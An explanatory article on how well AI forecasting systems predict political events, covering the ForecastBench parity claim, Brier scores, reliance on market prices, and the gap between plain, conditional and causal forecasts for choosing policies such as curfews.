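# AI forecasting in political decisions: advice, authorisation and accountability

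## What AI forecasting systems do and how well they predict

An AI forecasting system is software that gives probabilities for specified future events, such as an election result, a central bank's decision on interest rates, a ceasefire or a coup. It is now usually built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike most of what pundits offer, its forecasts can later be checked against what happened. Until recently only people could make such forecasts well. On some tests the software now does about as well as the best human forecasters, at a small fraction of the price, and governments have begun to take an interest. This raises the questions of what role such systems should have in political decisions, who could authorise one to act on its own predictions, and who is accountable when officials follow or ignore its recommendation.

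A foreign minister's forecasting system might give a 30% chance of a coup in an allied state before the end of the year. That is an alarming number for any country, though the coup probably won't happen. If there is no coup, that does not make the forecast wrong, because a 30% event fails to occur seven times in ten. She would learn little even from twenty such forecasts, because six coups would be expected on average but anything from two to ten would be unremarkable. In practice she will never see twenty, so her trust in the number has to rest on the system's record with other questions. It therefore matters how people measured that record and how much those questions resemble hers.

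### From a question to a probability

Forecasting starts with a precisely worded question. "Will there be a coup?" is too vague to forecast because a failed mutiny, a palace reshuffle or a president fleeing abroad might or might not count. A usable question specifies the country, the deadline and the source that will be used to decide the answer.

The next steps vary by company but follow a fairly standard outline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes the system built by Cassi AI, which then led the Institute's ranking. The software first generates sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves recent documents and filters out those that are outdated or irrelevant. Several language models each produce a forecast from the remaining documents, and another model analyses their reasoning and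 issues the final probability. For the coup, the sub-questions might be how often governments of this type have been overthrown by their own armies, whether the president has recently dismissed senior officers, and whether the soldiers have been paid.

Much of the competition between suppliers is over what goes in. The Hindustan Times reports that Mantic, a British start-up, gives its system specialist datasets from behind paywalls, while its rival Preseen is trying to score the track records of news pundits so as to know which ones to use. The amount of reading is large by human standards and cheap. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested "agents", meaning language models that call search and page-reading tools repeatedly before they answer. A typical agent ran through 50 to 300 search snippets and 5 to 20 full pages in five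 or six minutes, for between $0.14 and $0.55 a question. (They work for FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, so they have an interest in the subject.)

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a summer 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example of what a customer sees. Asked whether the rate of colds and similar infections in America would halve by 2040, FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 of credit to return a probability of 7%, four paragraphs of reasons and 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will know before 2040.

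Developers can test an AI system repeatedly on past questions, a method unavailable to human forecasters. They freeze a copy of the web at a past date, run the system on questions that have since been resolved, change the instructions, and run it again. If the model's training data extends past the freeze date, however, it may already contain the outcomes, a problem known as leakage. Liptay and colleagues noticed signs of this when they ran a newer Claude model on questions from late 2025. Tests on events that have not happened yet are therefore more persuasive.

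### Superforecasters, calibration and the Brier score

Nearly all these tests compare AI systems with human superforecasters. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting checkable political and economic predictions from experts in the 1980s. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that these experts did barely better than chance. Later tournaments identified a small group of people, many of them not specialists, who consistently did better than the rest. Companies and research bodies now hire these superforecasters.

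The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all the questions, where *f* is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The minister's 30% scores 0.09 if there is no coup and 0.49 if there is one. Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, and 0.30 by rounding down to zero.

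A low score takes two separate skills. Calibration means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Refinement, which some writers call discrimination, means giving different probabilities to the cases that turn out differently. Suppose that 30 out of 100 fragile states have a coup in some very bad year. A forecaster who says 30% for every state has perfect calibration and is no use to anyone, since the minister wants to know about *her* ally. Another forecaster says 60% for forty of the states, of which 24 have coups, and 10% for the other sixty, of which 6 do. The second forecaster has perfect calibration too, and has also sorted the states. In symbols, with *b* for the share of events that happened:

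Brier score = calibration error − refinement + *b*(1 − *b*)

The first forecaster gets 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and the second gets 0 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.15.

Of the four agents that Liptay and colleagues compared, the one built on xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best calibration (an error of 0.003) but the worst overall score (0.165), because its refinement was only 0.039. The agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had slightly worse calibration but refinement of 0.073, and it had the best score, 0.131. A minister who knows only that a system is "well calibrated" therefore knows little about how well it predicts overall. Suppliers combine models because errors that the models do not share partly cancel out in the average. In the same experiments, on a slightly smaller set of questions, the best single agent scored 0.130, a plain average of four agents scored 0.125, and a purpose-built system scored 0.119 at a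 cost of $1.68 a question.

Brier scores are hard to read, so the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, now publishes a rescaled version. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Applied to the invented forecasters above, it gives:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
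| Says 50% every time | 0.25 | 50 |
| Says 30% for every state | 0.21 | 54 |
| Sorts the states into 60% and 10% | 0.15 | 61 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 100 |

Superforecasters score about 69. Kučinskas and colleagues reported 70.6 and Harford, some months later, reported 68.9; the figure changes as the Institute re-estimates how hard the questions were. A forecaster would score 69 by giving a 69% probability to each event that then happened and 31% to each that did not. The score is not a percentage of correct answers, since a forecaster who gave 51% and 49% instead would be on the right side every time and score 51.

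A ministry that paid its supplier by the Index on a handful of questions would reward false confidence. The Forecasting Research Institute first claimed that the Index rewards honest reporting just as the Brier score does, but conceded the error after a reader objected. On a single question, the Index is 100 minus the gap in percentage points between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 0% or 100%. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance can therefore expect 58 points for reporting 30% and 70 for reporting zero. The ranking of systems is unaffected because it follows the underlying Brier scores.

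### The parity claim of July 2026

The claim that machines have caught up rests mainly on ForecastBench, the Institute's ongoing test. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from templates and public data series such as share prices or counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions", taken from platforms where people bet on events or record probabilities for them. Systems answer before anyone knows the outcome, so the answers cannot have leaked to them.

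In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41. Roughly, this means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance variation in the questions would still produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These results provide no good evidence of a difference. That is weaker than evidence of equality, because a noisy test can miss real differences. The Institute noted that the results are more consistent with the systems matching superforecasters than with outperforming them. On the Index, Harford puts the best specialised systems at 68.8, superforecasters at 68.9, ordinary people at 62.8 and language models without special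 tuning at a little over 61.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first AI system to do so. The Institute emphasises this result, with some reason. Dataset questions reward looking up numbers and computing base rates (how often such things happen in general), which suits software. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events, and forecasting a coup is closer to that kind of question.

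The human side of the comparison rests on limited data, though. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst who recomputed the leaderboard from its published data and code, reports in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024. Half of their score depends on the 57 market questions that have resolved, and the other half on 521 dataset questions. The AI systems have answered other questions since, and the Institute adjusts for this by estimating how difficult each question was.

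Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared about a week after the announcement. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in disputing the result, but its objections are specific. *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compared improving AI systems with a fixed set of human forecasts. The humans worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally argue in teams and revise as news comes in, and experiments have found that teams do better. Some of the "market questions" were also really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published in April, had already objected that the test has only yes-or-no questions, while the company's clients mostly want probabilities for several possible outcomes, with reasons.

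The frozen snapshot of human forecasts probably matters little, because human judgement has not changed much in two years, except that people now use AI too. But the Forecasting Research Institute itself says that the difficulty adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The objection about teams seems stronger, because a government that hired superforecasters would hire a team and ask for updates. However, a commenter on the Institute's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future*, pointed out that the comparison is also unfair to the models. The human figure is the median of a whole crowd, which is normally more accurate than its individual members, while each model is scored on its own. Cassi's ensemble only partly answers that complaint.

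For now, parity between AI systems and superforecasters is an extrapolation from one day in 2024. Testing it requires new human forecasts. The Institute has promised another superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and Harford reports that the Institute is still gathering forecasts.

### How much comes from the market price

Another objection is that a system can get a respectable score by copying other people's forecasts. For market questions, ForecastBench gives each participant the probability implied by other people's bets or votes. An earlier analysis by the Institute found that the forecasts of one OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the probabilities it was shown.

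Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed market price unchanged would have earned 70.93 on the Index for market questions in August 2026. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests at once. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so, scoring 76.6 and 75.6. Each beat the price on an uncorrected test (p = 0.004 and 0.017). These uncorrected results are reasonable to report because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand.

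The analysis is one person's unreviewed work, although the method is public. Dominus stresses that a forecast close to the market price was not necessarily copied from it, because good forecasters and good markets draw on the same news. The superforecasters also saw the prices. But the price made a large difference to the Institute's own baseline models, which lack the research tools of the specialised systems. The Institute runs these models in the benchmark with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, hardly better than forecasting 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, which is still worse than copying the price.

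This matters to the minister because prediction markets offer prices on famous questions, such as who will win an American election, but a possible coup in an ally of moderate importance may have no market, or one with too little trading for its price to mean much. She would most like to know how well the best systems forecast without a market price, and the ForecastBench leaderboard is not set up to show that.

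A smaller test gave a similar result. The Financial Times compared an AI system, the markets and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep later information out. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI system only matched the market and cited market trackers as its main anchor in its written rationales, while the superforecasters beat the market. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, the superforecasters held at 100% for a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The Fed sets rates eight times a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions, and Good Judgment employs the superforecasters whose success it reports. Matching a liquid market is a respectable result, but it gives a finance ministry little information beyond the market prices it can already see for free.

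### The Metaculus Cup

Head-to-head contests avoid the problem of the old baseline. Metaculus, a platform where people post probabilities and build a record, holds a seasonal cup in which humans and AI systems forecast the same questions over the same weeks. In the spring 2026 cup, humans took the top two places and Preseen's system came third. During the summer cup, forecasters on the site gave a bot a 15% chance of winning. A bot won on 5 September, and other AI systems came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. The questions covered topics such as restrictions on data centres, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and the price of Brent crude. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest.

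The winner was Jeffrey Liang of Texas, not one of the funded start-ups. He says he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on his system. If so, forecasting of this quality will not be limited to a few developers for long.

The result is limited evidence of skill, because a cup has about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, which leaves a lot to luck. Preseen's system that came third in the spring was around fortieth midway through the summer. The human entrants are also not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, called the recent tournaments "more like exhibition results" than stringent head-to-head matches. Metaculus (2026) said in February that its paid professional forecasters were still ahead of the models, and that on current trends the models would pass them by mid-2027. That projection was for standard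 models with a common prompt, and specialised systems do better.

It is not settled whether AI systems will become much better at forecasting. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves. Astral Codex Ten generally disagrees with them but admits it has found no decisive refutation. A score of 69 on the Index is consistent with either view, because it is well below 100 but nobody knows the highest attainable score. The answer affects how far a government should defer to AI forecasts. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, AI will offer ministers about the same accuracy as a good human team, but faster and cheaper.

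### Political questions and long horizons

Liptay and colleagues tested AI agents on a heavily political set of 1,417 questions. About 23% concern regulation and policy, 13% American government, 11% international security and diplomacy, and 10% court cases and investigations. They compared the agents with each other, not with people, but they also asked expert human forecasters to review 130 of the worst forecasts from the best single agent. The experts judged most of these forecasts sound, since unlikely events do sometimes happen, but found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24 cases. These errors tended to concern what leaders want and whether they will do what they say.

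In October 2025, for example, Nigeria's union of university lecturers began a two-week warning strike and announced that an indefinite one would follow. The systems forecast whether a nationwide strike of at least seven days would be declared before the end of the year. The agent gave 72%. It relied on the union president's statement that the next phase would be total, and treated this bargaining position as a commitment. But he had said at the same press conference that the union would meet to decide when to begin, so the decision was still open. FutureSearch's stronger system gave 30%, because talks had made progress on five of seven demands and this union usually gives the government a few weeks' grace. The union suspended the warning strike, and in December it signed an agreement with a 40% pay rise.

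Another error the experts listed was sticking to base rates after something had disrupted the process behind them. Both failings matter for forecasting coups, because generals don't announce their plans, presidents bluff, and the base rate is no longer a guide once the army splits. The stronger system avoided some of these mistakes, so they can be fixed. But the 24 errors were drawn from the worst tenth of the forecasts, so they don't give a failure rate for politics or anything else.

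The closest thing to a comparison with political scientists is Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). Bright Line Watch surveys academics about the health of American democracy, and in July 2026 it compared the answers of 568 of them with forecasts from the Metaculus crowd and from AI systems. The experts rated American democracy at 60 out of 100. The Metaculus forecasters predicted a rating of 51 at the end of the year, while the systems of Mantic and FutureSearch each forecast 56. The AI systems also gave a higher probability than the humans did that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in November. Both the experts and the AI systems rated it fairly likely that the Justice Department would investigate or prosecute a prominent opposition figure in 2027–2028.

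These are differences of opinion so far, and they will become evidence about accuracy only as the events resolve. Even then the comparison will be loose, because Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows that the experts answered on only six of the events and that the forecasts were made at different times. Mantic's forecasts are from 16 June, the experts' cutoff was 27 July, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. Bright Line Watch also corrects the experts' probabilities because their past forecasts were too pessimistic. The alternative to a machine's forecast is often a human one with known faults, which is also relevant when judging the political biases of language models.

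There is almost no evidence on how well AI systems forecast over long horizons. The questions from Liptay and colleagues ran for less than three months and the Metaculus Cup for about four. Good Judgment pointed out in April that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons. Human accuracy also falls as the horizon lengthens. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events from non-events about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks that humans still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though he says that capable AI systems have not existed long enough for anybody to test this. The existing evidence is therefore relevant to whether there will be a coup before December, but not to whether the alliance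 will outlast the decade.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that good forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress year after year. Some of the people its author consulted regard this as one big correlated miss and expect it to even out. Others suspect that extrapolating from base rates, which works nearly everywhere else, fails in this field. The post also reports that when the Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if some other event occurs.

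### Who buys the forecasts

Low cost explains much of the demand. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price a ministry could request forecasts about every ally each morning and after each rumour, instead of only on its gravest questions. Telling the Future argues that being able to keep asking questions may matter more than accuracy, because a single probability has never been much help to decision-makers. They want to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less so, and a machine can go on answering such questions for longer than a human panel can. Harford also sees a loss, because officials who work through possible futures together learn something that they don't get from buying a forecast.

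Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy forecasts because they can turn them into money at once, a founder of Preseen told AFP. Much less is public about governments' use of these systems. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, which carries the AFP report, says that Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry and "has also worked for the British government". The article doesn't identify a department, a contract or any question that Mantic answered. It is unclear whether the work was a short trial or a standing service, or whether a minister saw a figure like that 30%.

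## Whether a forecast can say which policy to choose

A foreign minister who believes a forecast of a 30% chance of a coup still has to decide how to respond. She could send a mediator, back the president in public, court the generals in private or stay out of it. To choose, she needs to know how much each option would raise or lower the chance of a coup, and she can't learn that from a more accurate estimate of the overall chance.

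A causal forecast would help a government choose a policy, because it gives the probability of an outcome if that policy were imposed. There is much less evidence about how well AI systems make causal forecasts than about how well they make plain forecasts of what will happen. ForecastBench, the basis of the Forecasting Research Institute's parity claim, scores plain forecasts, so a system could match superforecasters on it while predicting the effects of policies poorly.

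### Seeing a curfew and imposing one

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses standard notation to distinguish three kinds of forecast. Y is an outcome, such as unrest next week, and X is a policy, such as a curfew.

- P(Y) is the plain forecast: the probability of unrest, allowing for whatever the government is likely to do.
- P(Y | X) is the conditional forecast: the probability of unrest given that one observes a curfew.
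- P(Y | do(X)) is the causal forecast: the probability of unrest if somebody imposes a curfew, whatever would otherwise have led to one.

Conditional and causal forecasts can suggest opposite conclusions about a policy, even though they sound alike. For example, governments impose curfews when they expect trouble, so trouble may be more likely where there is a curfew, even though the curfew reduces it.

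Take an invented country where one week in five is tense. In tense weeks the probability of unrest is 50% without a curfew and 30% with one. In calm weeks it is 5% without and 3% with. The government imposes a curfew in 80% of tense weeks and 5% of calm ones. Over 1,000 weeks this gives:

| Kind of week | Weeks | Chance of unrest | Weeks with unrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense, curfew | 160 | 30% | 48 |
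| Tense, no curfew | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Calm, curfew | 40 | 3% | 1.2 |
| Calm, no curfew | 760 | 5% | 38 |

Of the 200 weeks with a curfew, 49.2 have unrest, so the conditional forecast with a curfew is 24.6%. Of the 800 weeks without one, 58 have unrest, which gives 7.3%. A minister who saw only these two numbers would conclude that curfews more than triple the risk, and would abolish them.

Now suppose the government imposed a curfew every week. There would be unrest in 60 of the 200 tense weeks and 24 of the 800 calm ones, or 8.4% of all weeks. If it never imposed one, the figures would be 100 and 40, or 14%. These are the causal forecasts, and they show that curfews work. They cut the risk by 40% in tense and calm weeks alike. The minister who abolished them would see unrest rise from 10.7% of weeks, the plain forecast under the old practice, to 14%. (They might still be a bad policy.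 Confining everybody for 1,000 weeks to prevent unrest in 56 of them is a high price.)

The conditional forecast is correct. Unrest occurs in 24.6% of weeks with a curfew, so a system that gave this number would be perfectly calibrated. Its expected Brier score on those weeks would be 0.185, against 0.212 for a system that gave the causal figure of 8.4% (lower is better). An ordinary forecasting test would therefore reward the number that misleads the minister, and a better score on such a test does not show that the problem has been solved.

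Prediction markets have the same difficulty. A market can take bets on what happens if a party wins an election, and refund them if it loses, but it can only pay out on events that people observe. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a bettor who thinks a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026. The bettor may be right because a bad economy would help the Democrats win and would then continue. Futarchy, the proposal to let markets of this kind choose policies, has to overcome this problem, and so do AI models that learn from market data. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) presents a "what-if" engine trained on prediction markets, but concedes that the engine's measure is conditional and not a true counterfactual.

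### Whether more variables close the gap

The minister in the invented country has an easy way out, which is to ask about tense weeks only. Then the comparison is 30% with a curfew against 50% without, and she gets the right answer. More generally, let *z* stand for the possible states of everything that influences both the policy and the outcome. Then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, *z*) × P(*z* | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, *z*) × P(*z*)

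The two forecasts differ only in the weight they give to tense weeks. The conditional forecast uses the share of curfew weeks that are tense, 80%, which gives 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 3% = 24.6%. The causal forecast uses the share of all weeks that are tense, 20%, which gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3% = 8.4%.

The optimistic view is based on the idea that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones, as people at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten. Ten yes-or-no variables, such as whether the country is at war or the economy was already weak, produce 1,024 combinations. Asking human forecasters for a probability in each would be impractical, but software could do it at extra expense. At least one company already tries something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

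The argument is sound if the system can measure the right variables, which is far from certain in politics. Suppose nobody outside the government can observe tension directly, and the system has to rely on press reports, which mention tension in 70% of tense weeks and 10% of calm ones. Adjusting for the reports changes the estimates to 20.8% with a curfew and 8.3% without. These are closer to the truth than before, but they still wrongly make curfews look harmful. Even if the press were right about 95% of tense weeks and 98% of calm ones, the estimates would be 12.2% and 11.7%, and curfews would still look slightly harmful.

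The data will often still lack information that the government had and the newspapers did not, such as a tip from an informer, because governments keep it secret. A ministry could give its own system access to its files, but that would help only with its own past decisions, and most of the examples come from other countries. Adjusting for some variables can also make the estimate worse. For example, adjusting for the size of crowds during a curfew would make curfews appear to have little effect, because they work by keeping crowds small.

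Suppliers are aware of the distinction. FutureSearch's customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, describes a function that takes a condition and returns two forecasts, one for the world where the condition holds and one where it doesn't. For anything the customer controls, such as how much to fund a project, the guide recommends a separate function, decision(), which forecasts the outcome of each option "under explicit intervention assumptions".

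However, the customer has to know which function to use. One example in the guide forecasts the revenue of AI companies if American export controls on computing power tighten. The conditional function suits an investor, who can only watch the controls, but an official who sets them needs decision() for the same question. The guide also advises that if the two conditional forecasts are nearly identical, the condition doesn't bear on the outcome. That advice is unsafe for anyone judging a policy, because a policy can have an effect even when the forecasts match. If the invented government imposed curfews in only 12.5% of tense weeks, there would be unrest in 13.4% of weeks with a curfew and 13.4% of weeks without, although each curfew would still cut the risk by 40%. The guide gives no accuracy figures for either function, and even a function described as "causal" has to take the informer into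 account.

### Tests on real policies

The Forecasting Research Institute earlier found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones. The systems it tested are now about a year out of date, and it is working on a new test. According to Astral Codex Ten, those systems seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden leap. They thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.

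Researchers can also test language models on policies whose effects economists have already measured. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) gave four models 40 such cases from peer-reviewed studies in 11 countries, using five styles of prompt and ten repetitions of each, for a total of 8,000 trials. The models answered 79.6% correctly, but 14 cases that needed only a yes or no raised this average, because the models scored 98.7% on them. On the other 26, they had to say whether the policy had increased something, decreased it or made no significant difference, and their accuracy was 69.3%.

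The cases varied in how intuitive the true answer was. Expanding Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, predictably increased the use of health care. More surprisingly, when day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, perhaps because the fine felt like a price. On the three-way questions the models scored 68.2% on obvious cases and 69% on counter-intuitive ones, so overall they did no worse when the answer was surprising. But prompting them to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious cases and only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. Yanjie He infers that the reasoning often starts from the intuitive answer and only partly moves away from it. On the day-care fines the models were right 39% of the time, hardly better than guessing among three options.

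Two other results seem more useful to a ministry. Telling the models that they were experienced econometricians reduced their accuracy on the three-way questions from 72% to 53.3%, mostly because they answered "no significant change" more often. A model may also repeat a department's view if an official writes it into the question, since accuracy fell to 34.2% when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had had no effect.

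The study is small and has a single author, and the three people who checked the labels "obvious" and "counter-intuitive" agreed only modestly. GPT-5.2 got 94.3% of the three-way questions right and GPT-4.1 only 51.7%, so newer models may do well on a test like this. But the study deliberately used well-known research that was probably in the models' training data. A high score therefore wouldn't show that a model can predict the effect of a policy nobody has tried, which is harder than explaining the effect of one that economists have already studied.

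Randomised experiments provide a better test, because the researchers impose the treatment. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants and asked GPT-4 to simulate the answers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, which equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology reported that the work has since appeared in *Nature*. This is the best evidence that language models can predict how interventions affect people. But the experiments measured changes in survey answers, which are very different from changes in behaviour under a policy such as a curfew.

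*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that models that matched people's survey answers about equally well differed widely in how accurately they estimated a message's effect. Choosing the prompt that best reproduced the answers made the effect estimates worse. A ministry that chose its supplier on plain forecasting accuracy could similarly end up with a model that is poor at estimating what a policy would change.

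### Rerunning history in Freeciv

Researchers cannot rerun a country with and without a curfew to measure the curfew's effect, but they can run this kind of experiment in a computer game. Freeciv is an open-source relative of the *Civilization* series, in which rival civilisations found cities, research technologies, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. Researchers save a game, copy it, change one thing in the copy and continue both versions. Apart from chance, the difference between the two versions is the causal effect of that change.

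Lee and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute gave models a written report on the state of a game at turn 60 and asked about events 30 to 210 turns later. In two pilots, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models forecast the altered game somewhat better when they knew about the change, with average gains between 0.013 and 0.062. This is a weak test, because the comparison forecasts ignored the change altogether. In a check with Claude Opus 4.5, adding a meaningless "if" clause barely changed the Brier score (0.165, against a baseline of 0.169), but the switch to a republic raised it to 0.360, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. Lee and colleagues call the causal part a demonstration. They also lack a useful human comparison, because the ten people in their pilot did no better than an uninformed guess on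 ordinary questions about the game.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger version, with eleven models, 475 game worlds and eleven kinds of intervention, including changes to a civilisation's treasury, its government and its attitude to its neighbours. They measured how much of the true effect a model captured:

Capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the real effects)

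A perfect forecast scores 1, and always predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds 100 gold and the model predicts 250, the error is 150 and the score is −0.5. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, so always predicting no effect would have beaten them. Nine scored below −0.3, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. Chance in the game limits even an ideal forecaster to about 0.39, but it cannot explain scores below zero.

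Most of the models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they badly misjudged its size. Depending on the model, between 17% and 35% of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice as large as the real effect. The researchers also tested placebo changes, which should have had almost no effect, and the models' forecasts typically moved about as much for these as for real changes. This would be a serious fault in an adviser. If a minister asks what would happen if she appointed a special envoy, the forecast will change, and she may mistake that change for the envoy's effect.

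Skill at plain forecasting was a poor guide to how well a model predicted effects or gave advice. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at predicting quantities such as the size of a treasury, but when predicting the direction of effects, it beat chance by only half as much as Opus 5 did. In a smaller experiment in 36 worlds, four models advised an AI player on its plans. Kimi K3 had the best plain forecasts of the four but lowered the player's average score, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 raised it.

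When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol extra tools and a manual with the rules of the game and regularities from 447 other worlds, its capture score rose from −0.60 to 0.13, and it largely stopped reacting to placebos. The weakness is therefore not a fixed property of language models, but no such manual exists for a real country.

It is debatable how much of this carries over to politics. Astral Codex Ten argues that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but that the gap between plain and causal forecasts need not differ between the two. However, language models have read far more about curfews than about Freeciv, and the game's opponents, unlike generals, follow fixed rules. Li and colleagues say that their benchmark does not validate policy recommendations for human societies. The results therefore cannot show how good AI advice on a curfew would be, but they are a good reason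 not to infer its quality from ForecastBench.

### Simulating a policy before adopting it

Some researchers want to go beyond single forecasts and simulate how a population would respond to a policy. The case for this is that governments have far more options than they can study. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, looked at ways to limit the harms of generative AI in the media. For political manipulation alone, members of the public had suggested 31 measures, such as better teaching of digital literacy, and these can form more than two billion packages. A language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if a package were in force, and a model aligned with the ratings of ordinary people judged how severe and widespread the harm still looked. A search program then kept and recombined the best packages.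 Each package's score was

α × (reduction in harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

where the user sets the weights α, β and γ. With equal weights the search chose a few cheap and popular measures, while a heavy weight on harm produced a long and varied list. This is a quick way to find packages worth a proper study, and Barnett and colleagues insist that such simulations should support and never replace decision-makers. They also acknowledge that they measure perceived reductions in harm, not actual ones. What the method finds, in effect, is policies that sound as if they would work in a story written by a language model.

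Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue against relying on simulations to choose policies. They say that one cannot validate a simulation in the usual way, by checking its accuracy, because the policies a government rejects never produce outcomes to check. They also worry about misuse, since a model of how immigrants respond to policy could help to design better services for them or to find the most effective way of deporting them. And they fear that simulations will turn political questions into technical ones, which legislators cannot challenge because they don't understand the model. They would allow such simulations only if the people simulated take part in the design, if the results for marginalised groups are not treated as neutral findings, and if identifiable people are accountable for the choices made.

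The technical objection is a little too strong. Governments run randomised trials of job schemes and tax letters, and a ministry could write down the simulated effect before each trial and compare it with the result. Over some years, these comparisons would show how well simulations forecast the effects of policies. But they would cover only policies that governments can randomise, and governments will not randomise curfews or alliances. For those, the sensible use of a simulation is to suggest options and possible side effects that people then examine by other means.

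### Forecasts that change what they predict

In politics, a forecast often affects events. Perdomo and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Such a forecast can be self-fulfilling, as in their standard example of a bank that predicts a customer will default, charges him a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and so makes default more likely. A forecast can also be self-defeating. If the police send more officers to a district because a model predicts crime there, they may deter the crime.

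The minister's coup warning may prevent the coup if she passes it to the president and he pays his soldiers, but it may trigger the coup if it leaks and wavering officers conclude that the president will lose power.

The problem that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts is older than computers. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought it made economic forecasting hopeless, as *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing on elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing on prices, replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes. Suppose the chance of unrest is 60% if nobody issues a warning, and that the police respond to warnings, so that each percentage point in the published forecast lowers the chance by half a point. A forecast of 60% would lower the chance to 30%, so it would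 be far too high. A forecast of 30% would lower it only to 45%, so it would be too low. A forecast of 40% would lower it to 40%, so it would match the chance it produced.

The consistent forecast is accurate but less useful than the inaccurate forecast of 60%, which leaves the country with less unrest. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes how accurate predictions can also cause harm. If a system predicts that peace talks will fail, and the government therefore withdraws its mediators, the talks will probably fail and the system's record will improve.

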